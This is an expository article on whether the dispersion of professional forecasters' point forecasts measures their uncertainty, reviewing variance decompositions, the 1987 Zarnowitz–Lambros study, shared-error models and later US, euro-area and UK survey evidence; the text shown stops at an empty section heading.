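# Forecaster disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty: what dispersion does and does not tell you

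## How disagreement differs from uncertainty, and the 1987 comparison

Forecaster disagreement is the spread of different people's predictions of the same quantity, such as next year's inflation rate. Central banks and research institutes regularly survey professional forecasters, and economists have often used the spread of the answers as a proxy for uncertainty, treating a wider spread as a sign that the outcome is harder to predict. But forecasters can agree without being confident, as when ten people all predict 2 percent inflation and each has little faith in the prediction.

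A *point forecast* is a single predicted number. A *density forecast* is one forecaster's set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, often given as a histogram or a few percentiles. In an example from *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1983), a respondent predicts the growth of gross national product (GNP, the value of what a country's residents produce in a year). The respondent puts a 10 percent chance on growth of 8.0 to 8.9 percent, 40 percent on 9.0 to 9.9, 35 percent on 10.0 to 10.9 and 15 percent on 11.0 to 11.9. The histogram has a mean of about 10 percent and a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points.

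That standard deviation, or its square, the variance, is the respondent's *individual uncertainty*, and its mean over all respondents is *average individual uncertainty*. *Disagreement*, or dispersion, is the spread of central forecasts across forecasters, also measured as a variance or standard deviation. Its great attraction is that anyone can compute it from point forecasts alone, whereas individual uncertainty requires density forecasts. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) point out in *Surveys of Professionals* that survey organisers do not specify whether the point forecast should be the mean, the median or the mode of the respondent's probabilities. In the algebra that links the two quantities, it is assumed to be the mean.

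### Four combinations

In the published version of their paper, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) defined "consensus" as the degree of agreement among point forecasts, so high consensus means low disagreement. (The *consensus forecast*, by contrast, is the mean or median of the point forecasts.) They drew the probability curves of three forecasters in four arrangements to show that consensus can be high or low whether uncertainty is high or low. The table illustrates the four cases with invented numbers for three people forecasting inflation in percent. The last two columns are variances.

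| Case | Central forecasts | Each forecaster's standard deviation | Disagreement | Average individual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High consensus, low uncertainty | 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| High consensus, high uncertainty | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Low consensus, low uncertainty | 0, 2, 4 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.25 |
| Low consensus, high uncertainty | 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.67 | 4 |

High consensus can coexist with high uncertainty. Suppose three economists use the same data and similar models, and all forecast inflation of 2 percent. They all know that a jump in the oil price could throw the forecast off by a couple of points, and if it does, they will all make the same error. Consensus can also be low when uncertainty is low, as when three economists from rival schools are each sure of their own model. At least one of them must be overconfident, because whatever inflation turns out to be,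 at least one will have missed it by four or more of their own standard deviations.

Disagreement works as a proxy for uncertainty only if these two mismatched cases are rare. Zarnowitz and Lambros gave a reason why they might be. After a run of successes, forecasters may narrow their probability distributions and their forecasts may also move closer together. After a run of failures, the reverse may happen, so that consensus and confidence rise and fall together. Whether this happens has to be measured.

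### The variance identity

Survey organisers often average all the density forecasts into one *pooled distribution*. It describes a two-step lottery: pick a forecaster at random, then draw an outcome from that forecaster's probabilities. Write mᵢ and sᵢ² for the mean and variance of forecaster i's density forecast, n for the number of forecasters, and m for the average of the means. The pooled distribution has mean m. Each forecaster's expected squared outcome is mᵢ² + sᵢ², and the pooled distribution's is the average of these. Subtracting m² leaves

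pooled variance = (1/n) Σ sᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − m)²

or, in words, average individual uncertainty plus disagreement. Wallis (2005), in *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts*, proposed the statistical model behind this, a finite mixture distribution, and Boero, Smith and Wallis (2008), in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Prediction*, put the identity to practical use: they subtracted disagreement from the pooled variance to obtain average individual uncertainty without having to estimate a variance for every single histogram.

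Take the two mismatched panels from the table. Forecasts of 2, 2, 2, each with a standard deviation of 2, have a pooled variance of 0 + 4 = 4. Forecasts of 0, 2, 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, have a pooled variance of 2.67 + 0.25 = 2.92. An analyst who sees only the point forecasts will call the 0, 2, 4 panel the uncertain one and the 2, 2, 2 panel certain. By the forecasters' own probabilities the order is the other way round, and the gap is a factor of sixteen in variance. (The terms add up only as variances, and only with n as the divisor. The usual sample formula, which divides by n − 1, would give a disagreement of 4 for the 0, 2, 4 panel.)

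Which quantity should be called uncertainty is open to argument. Someone with no reason to trust one forecaster above another might adopt the pooled distribution as their own belief, and for that person disagreement is part of the uncertainty. Boero and colleagues and Clements and colleagues both prefer average individual uncertainty as the collective measure, because the pooled variance grows whenever point forecasts move further apart, even if no forecaster has become less sure. Under either definition, disagreement alone is not an adequate measure, because it is at most one component of the pooled variance and is not part of average individual uncertainty.

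### Yes/no questions

The identity also applies to events that either happen or do not, if the outcome is coded as 1 or 0. A forecaster who gives the event probability p has an individual variance of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50 percent. If everyone says 50 percent, dispersion is zero and uncertainty is at its maximum. If half the forecasters say 10 percent and half say 90 percent, each has an individual variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each probability is 0.4 from the average of 0.5, so disagreement is 0.4² = 0.16. The two add up to a pooled variance of 0.25, the same as when everyone says 50 percent.

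The pooled variance of a yes/no outcome depends only on the average probability. Two panels with the same average therefore have the same total variance, and the panel with more disagreement must have less individual uncertainty, which is the opposite of what the proxy assumes. Disagreement can be a useful proxy for a yes/no question only when the average changes, and the average can already be observed directly. In surveys, some economic forecasters answer a question of this kind by reporting the probability that output will decline, and Clements (2008), in *Consensus and uncertainty*, examined disagreement and uncertainty in those answers.

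### Why economists used dispersion

Inflation was high and erratic in the 1970s, and economists wanted to know whether uncertainty about it, apart from inflation itself, harmed employment, output or the bond market. To test this, they needed a yearly measure of uncertainty. Almost no surveys asked respondents for probabilities, but point forecasts were plentiful, especially from Joseph Livingston, a newspaper columnist who polled economists twice a year. Several studies therefore used the standard deviation of the Livingston inflation forecasts as their measure of "inflation uncertainty".

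Bomberger and Frazer (1981) tried to justify using disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty in their paper *Interest Rates, Uncertainty and the Livingston Data*. They compared the dispersion of the Livingston forecasts from 1952 to 1977 with a weighted average of the forecasters' past errors, reasoning that people who have recently been badly wrong should be less sure of themselves. The two measures had a correlation of about 0.88 (r² = 0.77).

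Zarnowitz and Lambros called Bomberger and Frazer's result suggestive but inconclusive. They argued that past errors are only one source of uncertainty. Forecasters also have to weigh the newest indicators, possible policy changes and events abroad, and these signals can conflict even when recent forecasts have been accurate. They also noted that errors in the Livingston forecasts were serially correlated, meaning that a miss in one survey tended to be followed by a similar miss in the next, and that this persistence could account for much of the association. A more basic problem is that Bomberger and Frazer had no measure of what forecasters believed about their own chances of error, so they were testing one proxy for uncertainty against another.

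### The 1987 study

The data for a direct test came from a quarterly survey that the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research (ASA-NBER) had run since 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Respondents gave point forecasts and also filled in histograms for the annual percentage change in GNP and in the implicit price deflator, a broad measure of inflation. Zarnowitz and Lambros knew of no other survey that regularly produced numerical answers about uncertainty. From the 51 surveys between late 1968 and mid-1981, they kept the 80 respondents, out of 192, who had answered at least twelve times. They then matched each histogram with the same person's point forecast for the same year, which left 1,673 histograms for GNP and 1,705 for inflation.

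They sorted these by horizon, the time between forecast and outcome. The forecasts were made from about four and a half quarters to about one and a half quarters before the end of the target year. Point forecasts and histogram means agreed closely on average, though not for every forecaster every time, so doubt about what the point forecasts represented does not invalidate the comparison.

The table shows the averages over the years, as standard deviations in percentage points, and the correlation over time between disagreement and average individual uncertainty.

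| Variable and horizon | Disagreement | Average individual uncertainty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNP, 1 (shortest) | 0.39 | 0.81 | −0.24 |
| GNP, 2 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| GNP, 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| GNP, 4 (longest) | 1.14 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Inflation, 1 (shortest) | 0.34 | 0.76 | −0.28 |
| Inflation, 2 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Inflation, 3 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Inflation, 4 (longest) | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

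Disagreement is smaller than average individual uncertainty in seven of the eight rows, the exception being GNP at the longest horizon. It also rises steeply with the horizon, roughly tripling for GNP, while average individual uncertainty rises by about a fifth. Boero and colleagues remark that the 1987 authors used standard deviations, for which the variance identity does not hold, and "seem unaware" of this. Squaring the figures approximately restores the identity. Disagreement then makes up about a sixth of the pooled variance of inflation at the shortest horizon and two fifths at the longest, and well over half for GNP at the longest. Because dispersion captures a varying share of the total, using it to compare short-range with long-range forecasts would greatly exaggerate the difference in how unsure the forecasters felt.

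The same exaggeration appears from year to year. At the shortest horizon, disagreement about inflation averaged 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Average individual uncertainty was higher, at 0.76, but had a standard deviation of only 0.06. Zarnowitz and Lambros found the steadier series more believable. They reasoned that economies have considerable inertia and that professional forecasters know this, so real uncertainty is unlikely to vary as much as dispersion does. They concluded that dispersion probably often understates the level of uncertainty and may overstate its changes.

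This is a judgement about plausibility, and the histograms have faults of their own. The bins were one percentage point wide, and the 1987 paper assumed that probability was spread evenly within each, so even a respondent who put everything in one bin would have a standard deviation of 0.29. The paper discarded the 116 such replies as unusable, but they were too few to shift the averages much. Density forecasts can also be wrong. At the longest horizon, the average of the histogram means had a root-mean-square error of about 1.7 percentage points against actual inflation, twice the average individual uncertainty of 0.86. The histograms measure how unsure respondents were, and in the 1970s respondents were too confident.

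Disagreement can misstate the level of uncertainty and still be a useful proxy if the two move together, but the 1987 evidence that they do is mixed. In regressions of average individual uncertainty on disagreement, most of the statistically significant slopes were around 0.1 to 0.2, so a one-point rise in disagreement went with a rise of 0.1 to 0.2 points in uncertainty. With all horizons pooled, the inflation equation has an intercept of 0.74 and a slope of 0.18. Doubling disagreement from 0.34 to 0.68 therefore raises predicted uncertainty only from 0.80 to 0.86.

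The pooled correlations are higher, at 0.71 for GNP and 0.53 for inflation, partly because both disagreement and uncertainty are larger for longer forecasts. But adding separate terms for horizon to the equation shrank the slopes only modestly, and they stayed significant. The 1987 paper treats this as some direct support for the common assumption that people who differ more are also less sure. That seems fair as a claim about direction, but the size of a change in dispersion is a very poor guide to the size of the change in uncertainty.

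The choice of measure could also greatly affect a researcher's conclusions. One popular hypothesis held that higher expected inflation leads to more uncertainty about inflation. Zarnowitz and Lambros found strong support for it when they used average individual uncertainty, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.95 at every horizon but the shortest. They found almost no support when they used disagreement among the same forecasters.

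### Bunching

Zarnowitz and Lambros suggested in the 1983 version that the link between disagreement and uncertainty was loose because forecasters may bunch together when uncertainty is high. Forecasters who know the outlook is uncertain have more reason to find out what others think and to stay close to them. They would rather "share in common errors than risk making eccentric errors", because a forecaster who is wrong along with others has less to explain. If this were the only effect, disagreement would fall as uncertainty rose, and the correlations would be negative. Only the two correlations at the shortest horizon are negative, and neither differs reliably from zero. Zarnowitz and Lambros thought that bunching and its opposite may both occur and partly cancel out.

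Later research on this behaviour, usually called herding, is inconclusive. Meade and Driver (2023), in *Differing behaviours of forecasters of UK GDP growth*, found no agreed definition of the term across the studies they reviewed. Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, reported that forecasters exaggerate their differences at most horizons and tend to herd at the shortest, which would fit the negative signs in the 1987 table. But Clements (2018), in *Do macroforecasters herd?*, showed that the standard tests indicate herding where there is none if forecasts differ only because of noise, and concluded that US forecasts from 1981 to 2013 do not support the claim that forecasters herd.

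The type of uncertainty may matter too. In *Uncertainty and macroeconomic forecasts*, Qiu, Deschamps and Liu (2024) found that disagreement in Bloomberg's survey of economists was high when macroeconomic uncertainty was high but low when financial uncertainty was high. They interpreted the low disagreement as forecasters staying close to the consensus. But the forecasts were also more accurate at those times, so the agreement may have been at least partly real. Bunching around the consensus is a reason to distrust a narrow spread in uncertain times, but nobody has shown that it explains the weak correlations of 1987.

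### The Livingston result

Zarnowitz and Lambros found the strongest support for the proxy when they compared the dispersion of the Livingston inflation forecasts, which earlier economists had used, with average individual uncertainty in the ASA-NBER survey. The correlation was 0.85 when they combined Livingston's six-month forecasts and 0.81 with the twelve-month ones. Both are far higher than anything they found for inflation within the ASA-NBER survey. They called the evidence noteworthy and, as far as they knew, the first of its kind. They thought the correlations were high partly because the comparison left out the shortest horizon, where the link between dispersion and uncertainty is weakest.

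Each correlation rests on 13 yearly observations, a few of them interpolated. Without those years, both correlations are about 0.79. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.81 from 13 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.94, and even that range assumes the years were independent, which they were not. Both series also rose strongly with expected inflation, so one inflationary decade could have produced much of the correlation. Livingston dispersion also magnified differences in uncertainty, since it was 0.35 to 0.55 points higher for each extra tenth of a point of average individual uncertainty.

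Zarnowitz and Lambros acknowledged that none of their series had more than 13 annual observations and that some had only 10. They warned that pooling the horizons was no substitute for a longer run of matched point and density forecasts.

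## The case for dispersion, and the shared uncertainty it omits

Zarnowitz and Lambros wanted longer series, and by the end of the 1990s economists had them. The newer studies make a better case for dispersion than the 1987 data could. One practical advantage is that disagreement is available on the day the point forecasts come out. It can widen as soon as news divides forecasters, whereas a measure built from past errors reacts only after they have been wrong. *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, points out that disagreement also tends to rise and fall with measures built in quite different ways, such as counts of newspaper articles that mention economic uncertainty.

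### Evidence from long US samples

In *Disagreement as a Measure of Uncertainty*, Bomberger (1996) used Livingston survey forecasts of inflation from 1946 to 1994 to test whether disagreement at the time of a forecast predicted the size of the later error. Bomberger compared disagreement with ARCH (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), a standard model in which large recent errors raise the expected variance of the next one. Disagreement had a large positive effect on the variance of later errors. It also did better than ARCH, both for the survey's own errors and for those of a quarterly inflation model by Robert Engle, who invented ARCH.

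Rich and Butler (1998) disputed this in a reply with the same title. A twelve-month Livingston forecast made in December overlaps by six months with the one made in June, so a single shock can cause errors in both. Bomberger's estimation method did not allow for this. Using a method that did, Rich and Butler found that disagreement had no significant predictive power once they controlled for ARCH effects. That undermines the claim that dispersion outperforms ARCH, but dispersion could still be informative on its own. Bomberger and Frazer had found in 1981 that it moved closely with past errors, which ARCH also uses, so it could add little to ARCH even if it is informative alone.

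In *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, the working-paper version of a 2003 article, Giordani and Söderlind (2000) used the same survey as Zarnowitz and Lambros, with data from 1969 to 1999. They kept only the first-quarter surveys, because the horizon in other quarters seemed inconsistent before 1981, and dropped 1985, when 60 percent of the probability fell in an open-ended bottom bin. They fitted a normal curve to each histogram, choosing the mean and variance that best reproduced the reported probabilities.

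They also guarded against outliers. For individual uncertainty they took the median across forecasters, and for disagreement they took half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the forecasters' means, which equals the standard deviation if the means are normally distributed. This robust measure lowered the average variance of the means from 0.66 to 0.35. Giordani and Söderlind thought outliers probably explained why disagreement had varied so much in the 1987 study.

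Disagreement had a correlation of 0.85 with the standard deviation of the pooled distribution and 0.46 with median individual uncertainty. Giordani and Söderlind concluded that disagreement was a good proxy. In a revision with data to 2001, they called it a better proxy than earlier work had indicated and reported similar results for output growth. But some of the 0.85 correlation is there by construction, because disagreement is one of the two components of the pooled variance. The correlation of 0.46 is the fairer test, and it means disagreement leaves about four fifths of the year-to-year variation in individual uncertainty unexplained.

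Another objection to fitting normal curves is that some respondents fill only one or two bins, which is too little information to determine a variance. If someone puts 40 percent in one bin and 60 percent in the next, each a percentage point wide, a curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 reproduces that answer almost perfectly, and so does one with 0.3. The fitted uncertainty of the most confident forecasters is therefore close to arbitrary. Giordani and Söderlind acknowledged this in a footnote and noted that one could instead subtract disagreement from the pooled variance, as Boero and colleagues later did. Using the median reduces the effect as long as such respondents are a minority. Wide bins make the problem worse, and the bins were two points wide from late 1981 to 1991, but the main findings held when Giordani and Söderlind used two-point bins for every year.

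Rich and Tracy found only "mixed support" for the proxy in the same US survey, using the variance identity and entropy (another measure of how widely a forecaster's probabilities are spread). In *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, they and Song found a very weak relationship between disagreement and uncertainty in the euro area.

### Shared and individual errors

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, offered an explanation of why the proxy works better at some times than at others. They split each forecast error into two parts. Write A for the outcome and Fᵢ for forecaster i's prediction. Then

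A − Fᵢ = λ + εᵢ

where λ is the shared error, the same for everyone, and εᵢ is the individual error, peculiar to forecaster i. Let S be the variance of λ and vᵢ the variance of εᵢ. If the two parts are uncorrelated, forecaster i's error variance is S + vᵢ. Averaging over n forecasters gives

U = S + (1/n) Σ vᵢ

where U is average individual uncertainty, provided that forecasters judge their own error variances correctly.

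The next step is to find out what disagreement measures. Rearranging the first equation gives Fᵢ = A − λ − εᵢ. Since A and λ are the same for everyone, they cancel when one forecast is compared with the average forecast, and only differences in the individual errors remain. If those errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated with one another, the expected variance of the forecasts is (1 − 1/n) times the average of the vᵢ. With forty forecasters that is 97.5 percent of the average, near enough to treat the two as equal. Writing D for disagreement, the result is

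U = S + D

So disagreement measures the part of uncertainty specific to each forecaster and omits the part they share. Disagreement is already included in average individual uncertainty here, whereas the variance identity for the pooled distribution adds the two together.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that individual errors are uncorrelated. If the panel instead consists of two equal camps, each with its own model, and everyone in a camp makes the same individual error, disagreement captures on average only half the variance of those errors. The other half ends up in the gap between U and D. If there is only one camp, disagreement is zero, however bad its model. The assumption that errors have mean zero can also fail. A permanent optimist and a permanent pessimist disagree by the same amount every year, which adds to dispersion but doesn't indicate how uncertain a particular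 year is.

The shared error is the sum of the shocks that affect all forecasters between the forecast and the outcome. Someone forecasting this year's growth in January faces nearly a year of possible wars, policy changes and financial trouble, while someone forecasting it in October faces only a few months. If the shocks are independent, their variances add, so S grows with the horizon. Disagreement comes from differences in data, models and judgement on the day of the forecast, and these need not grow at the same rate. In turbulent times each shock has a larger variance, so S rises even if all forecasters respond in the same way. Dispersion should therefore be most useful at short horizons and in calm periods, when S is small or at least steady.

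Lahiri and Sheng found support for this in density forecasts from the same US survey. The effect of the horizon is easiest to see with invented figures, here variances for forecasts of growth in gross domestic product (GDP):

| Horizon | Average individual uncertainty (U) | Disagreement (D) | Gap (U − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Four quarters | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In this example, disagreement makes up half of uncertainty at one quarter ahead but only a third at four quarters. Uncertainty triples over that range while disagreement doubles, so an analyst with only the point forecasts would underestimate how much more uncertain the longer forecast is.

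The 1987 averages for GNP do not fit this pattern. Disagreement rose much faster with the horizon than individual uncertainty did, and exceeded it at the longest horizon. Under the model this should not happen, because individual uncertainty minus disagreement equals S, a variance, which cannot be negative. Outliers may have inflated the disagreement figures, and overconfident forecasters may have understated their own uncertainty.

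Noise in measured disagreement can also hide a real link between disagreement and uncertainty. With both expressed as variances, a regression of uncertainty on disagreement should have a coefficient of one if the shared-error variance, S, is constant, and above one if shared and individual errors both grow in bad times. But a panel of a few dozen forecasters gives an imprecise estimate of disagreement, D, and imprecision in a predictor biases its coefficient towards zero.

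### Three variances for one forecast

The invented four-quarter figures also show how much depends on whose uncertainty is at issue. Under Lahiri and Sheng's model, they imply three different variances:

| Quantity | Formula | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a large panel's consensus forecast | S | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Error of a typical forecaster | S + D | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| Pooled distribution | S + 2D | 1.6 | 1.26 |

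In a large panel, individual errors average out, so the mean forecast contains only the shared error. A single forecaster's prediction contains both individual and shared error. The pooled distribution has the largest variance because it counts disagreement twice, once in each forecaster's own uncertainty and again in the distance between the forecasters' means.

Giordani and Söderlind had already reached much the same result with a simple model in which every forecaster receives a different signal about inflation and uses it optimally. The natural argument for the pooled distribution is that a reader does not know which forecast to trust and must add this uncertainty to the uncertainty within each forecast. They rejected this argument for forecasters who know the limits of their own information, because such forecasters have already allowed for what others may know. The argument works better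 when two doctors give different diagnoses with complete confidence, since the patient should then be uncertain even though neither doctor is.

Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2022), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that a policymaker with several expert forecasts should take the uncertainty of the combination to be that of a typical forecaster drawn at random from the panel. This measure includes disagreement once, and they prefer it to the smallest of the three variances. Their reasons include the way central banks communicate uncertainty through fan charts, which show a widening band around the forecast. This is a reasonable convention for public communication, and it protects against trusting an average too much. But if the model is right, the 1.2 in the example is too large as an estimate of how far the average will miss.

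### Removing disagreement from the pool

Knüppel and Krüger, in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, reach the double-counting result without assuming anything about how errors are correlated. They start from the fact that the forecasters' average squared error exactly equals the squared error of their mean forecast plus disagreement. If two people predict 1 and 5 and the outcome is 2, their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Their mean forecast, 3, has a squared error of 1, and disagreement is 4.

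If each forecaster's stated variance is right on average, average individual uncertainty equals the expected squared error of the mean forecast plus expected disagreement. The pooled variance adds disagreement to this average again, so it overstates the expected squared error of the mean forecast by twice the disagreement.

Their remedy is a "centred" pool, which shifts every forecaster's distribution to the same mean before averaging them. This removes the disagreement term and halves the excess. Removing the rest would mean subtracting disagreement a second time, which is difficult in practice because its expected value is unknown.

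Disagreement could still be useful if it were larger in the years when the mean forecast missed badly. Knüppel and Krüger show that it is uncorrelated with those misses if forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal, the forecasts are unbiased and the average uses the best possible weights, but these conditions are strict. When the variance of the outcome changes over time, disagreement can predict the misses, which would be consistent with Bomberger's finding, though it may add no information beyond the variances forecasters state themselves.

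A test on US inflation from 1976 to 2018 compared a pool that includes disagreement in its variance with a centred pool that leaves it out. Each pool combined a model built around survey point forecasts with a purely statistical one. With equal weights, the two pools did not differ significantly one quarter ahead. At longer horizons the centred pool scored better, significantly so in nearly every case, but the gains were small. The test also somewhat favoured the centred pool, because both models' variances were already too large and adding disagreement could only increase them.

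*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) extends the theory to yes/no events and other kinds of outcome. If forecasters assess their own accuracy correctly, the average of their probabilities is underconfident, because disagreement makes the average both more cautious and more accurate. For a numerical quantity, averaging the forecasters' percentiles instead of their probabilities usually gives a narrower distribution, but under the same assumption the result is still not overconfident.

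All these results depend on forecasters knowing how accurate they are, and in surveys they often do not. Knüppel and Krüger concede that the extra width of a pool can be desirable when individual variances are too small. Giordani and Söderlind checked how often actual inflation fell inside bands centred on the mean forecast, with widths from three different measures:

| Intended coverage | Pooled distribution | Median individual uncertainty | Disagreement alone |
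|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 84% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 55% |
| 80% | 84% | 68% | 39% |
| 66% | 58% | 35% | 29% |

The pooled distribution comes closest throughout. In theory, the bands based on individual uncertainty should have been too wide for a mean forecast, but they were too narrow. With only about thirty years of data, the difference between 81 and 90 percent coverage is about three years, so Giordani and Söderlind acknowledged that the small sample might explain it. The gap at the 66 percent level is harder to explain that way. Bands based on disagreement alone failed badly at every level, as expected of a measure that omits the error forecasters share.

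Pooling may still not widen the distribution enough. Suppose forecasters' 90 percent intervals cover only 75 percent of outcomes. If errors are roughly normal, the true error variance is then about twice the stated variance. In the four-quarter example, pooling raises the variance only from 1.2 to 1.6, so adding disagreement would correct only part of the shortfall.

Disagreement and overconfidence have different causes, so disagreement won't necessarily be the right size to offset overconfidence. A more direct correction is to rescale the distributions using past errors. Knüppel and Krüger also tried this, and a centred pool with rescaled variances scored best at most horizons beyond the first quarter.

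## The case against: surveys where dispersion barely tracks uncertainty

Disagreement can be a component of uncertainty and still be a poor proxy for it, if the rest of uncertainty moves separately. Critics therefore want dispersion not just to correlate positively with uncertainty but to account for much of its movement, in both calm and turbulent periods. In several surveys with density forecasts, dispersion does not account for much of that movement in either kind of period.

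### Averages in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999. Unlike the US survey, it asks for forecasts at a constant horizon, so answers are comparable from one quarter to the next. Rich and colleagues measured disagreement and uncertainty in two ways. One used the variance identity, subtracting disagreement from the variance of the pooled distribution to get uncertainty. The other measured uncertainty by the median forecaster's interquartile range (the width of the middle half of a distribution) and disagreement by the interquartile range of the point forecasts. The table gives the correlations between disagreement and uncertainty over time from their 2012 working paper.

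| Forecast | Identity, 1999–2011 | Interquartile, 1999–2011 | Identity, to mid-2007 | Interquartile, to mid-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, year ahead | 0.46 | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.51 |
| Inflation, following year | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.37 | −0.53 |
| Growth, year ahead | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Growth, following year | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.46, disagreement explains only about a fifth of the variation in uncertainty. Before the financial crisis, six of the eight correlations are negative. The identity could produce some of this, because uncertainty is calculated by subtracting disagreement, so any error that raises measured disagreement lowers measured uncertainty. In the second quarter of 2003, for example, a single forecaster who expected inflation of −1 percent raised measured disagreement and lowered measured uncertainty, and Rich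 and colleagues dropped that observation. But the interquartile ranges do not have this problem, and they give the most negative correlations for inflation.

Rich and colleagues also dropped the year-ahead growth forecasts from the first quarter of 2009. The lowest bin on the form was "−1 percent or less", and forecasters put over 60 percent of all their probability there. The histograms therefore looked narrow, and measured uncertainty fell during a deep recession while disagreement jumped. Dropping the quarter was reasonable, but it may have removed one of the quarters when dispersion was most informative.

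In a 2016 study with Joshua Abel as first author, Rich and colleagues added unemployment forecasts and again concluded that dispersion is not a reliable proxy for uncertainty.

Glas (2020), in *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage*, used the same survey up to 2018 and agreed that disagreement is generally a poor proxy for uncertainty. But Glas also found that the strength of the link depends on the dispersion statistic, the variable and the horizon. The table above shows differences across all three. For year-ahead inflation, switching from the identity to interquartile ranges cuts the correlation from 0.46 to 0.17.

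It also matters whether disagreement is measured from the point forecasts or from the means of the histograms. Giordani and Söderlind used histogram means, and Rich and colleagues objected to this. Their objection matters in practice because anyone who needs a proxy has only the point forecasts. By contrast, Glas found that the assumed shape of each forecaster's distribution had little influence, as did forecasters joining and leaving the panel.

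A weak proxy can also mislead economists about what drives uncertainty. In *Inflation uncertainty, disagreement and monetary policy*, Glas and Hartmann (2016) found that average individual uncertainty about inflation is higher when monetary policy is expansionary, while disagreement rises when policy is contractionary. An economist who used dispersion to measure uncertainty would therefore get the sign of its relationship with monetary policy wrong.

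### Individual forecasters

Averages may hide a link between a forecaster's uncertainty and their distance from the others. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy 2018; revised version in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, 2021) looked for such a link in the ECB survey from 1999 to 2017. It measured uncertainty as the interquartile range of each forecaster's own histogram, and distance as the average absolute gap between that person's point forecast and everyone else's. If three people forecast 1.0, 1.5 and 2.6 percent, the third is 1.6 from the first and 1.1 from the second, so the third person's distance is 1.35, compared with 0.8 for the second.

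Forecasters who were one percentage point further from the others on growth had interquartile ranges only 0.11 points wider on average, and distance explained 0.6 percent of the variation in uncertainty. For inflation, the ranges were also 0.11 points wider, and distance explained 0.5 percent of the variation. For unemployment, they were 0.05 points wider, which was not reliably different from zero. When Rich and Tracy allowed each date and each forecaster to have a separate average level of uncertainty, all three differences became negligible.

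They also tried the Wasserstein distance between whole histograms, which averages the gaps between two distributions at each percentile. Two histograms of the same shape whose centres are one point apart have a distance of one. This measure was more strongly linked to uncertainty, with slopes of 0.39 to 0.52, but it still explained less than a tenth of the variation. Part of the link is nearly automatic, because someone with an unusually wide histogram is far from the others by this measure even if all the central forecasts agree. The measure also cannot serve as a proxy, because anyone with the histograms to compute it can measure uncertainty directly.

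Rich and Tracy's explanation is that a forecaster's uncertainty is largely a lasting personal trait, while disagreement varies with the survey date. The table shows how much of the variation in each they attributed to the date and to the forecaster.

| Variable | Distance from others: date | Distance from others: person | Uncertainty: date | Uncertainty: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 44% | 6% | 8% | 48% |
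| Inflation | 29% | 9% | 11% | 46% |
| Unemployment | 36% | 8% | 12% | 39% |

Forecasters in the quarter of the panel most uncertain about growth had a 75 percent chance of being in that quarter again in the next survey. Those in the quarter whose growth forecasts were furthest from the others' had a 33 percent chance of remaining there, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance.

This is weaker evidence against using dispersion as a proxy than it looks. Economists who do so are comparing dates, and the date accounts for very little of the variation in individual uncertainty. Suppose the parts of growth uncertainty and distance that vary by date were perfectly correlated, and the remaining parts were unrelated. Distance would then explain 0.44 × 0.08, or about 3.5 percent, of the variation in individual uncertainty. Rich and Tracy found 0.6 percent, about a sixth of this maximum, which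 corresponds to a correlation over time of about 0.4. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for inflation and less than 0.2 for unemployment. Those would be weak proxies, but for growth and inflation the link is not as close to zero as the raw percentages suggest.

### Large and small swings

The most favourable evidence in this literature comes from economists who had earlier been sceptical. Boero, Smith and Wallis found only a weak correlation in the Bank of England's survey of outside forecasters from 1996 to 2005, when inflation stayed between 1.9 and 3.2 percent. They then repeated the exercise with 27 quarterly surveys from 2006 to 2012, a period that includes the financial crisis. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2014), in *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters’ Uncertainty*, report these correlations between disagreement and average individual uncertainty:

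| Horizon | Inflation | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Two years ahead | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Three years ahead | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Neither disagreement nor uncertainty moved much in the first two years. Both then jumped as the crisis spread, disagreement proportionately more. Boero and colleagues concluded that dispersion is a useful proxy "when it exhibits large fluctuations" and that small quarterly movements carry little information. They thought this could also explain the conflicting US results, since the 1987 study covered the inflationary 1970s, while the later, less favourable studies added two calm decades.

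That is plausible, but the British correlations depend heavily on one event. Two series that both jump in the same crisis will be highly correlated even if they are barely related at other times. The euro area went through the same crisis, but its correlations stayed low. Disagreement there rose sharply and then fell back to roughly its old range, while uncertainty rose and stayed high. By 2011, an analyst looking only at dispersion would have wrongly concluded that forecasters were about as sure as they had been before the crisis.

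### The return of high inflation

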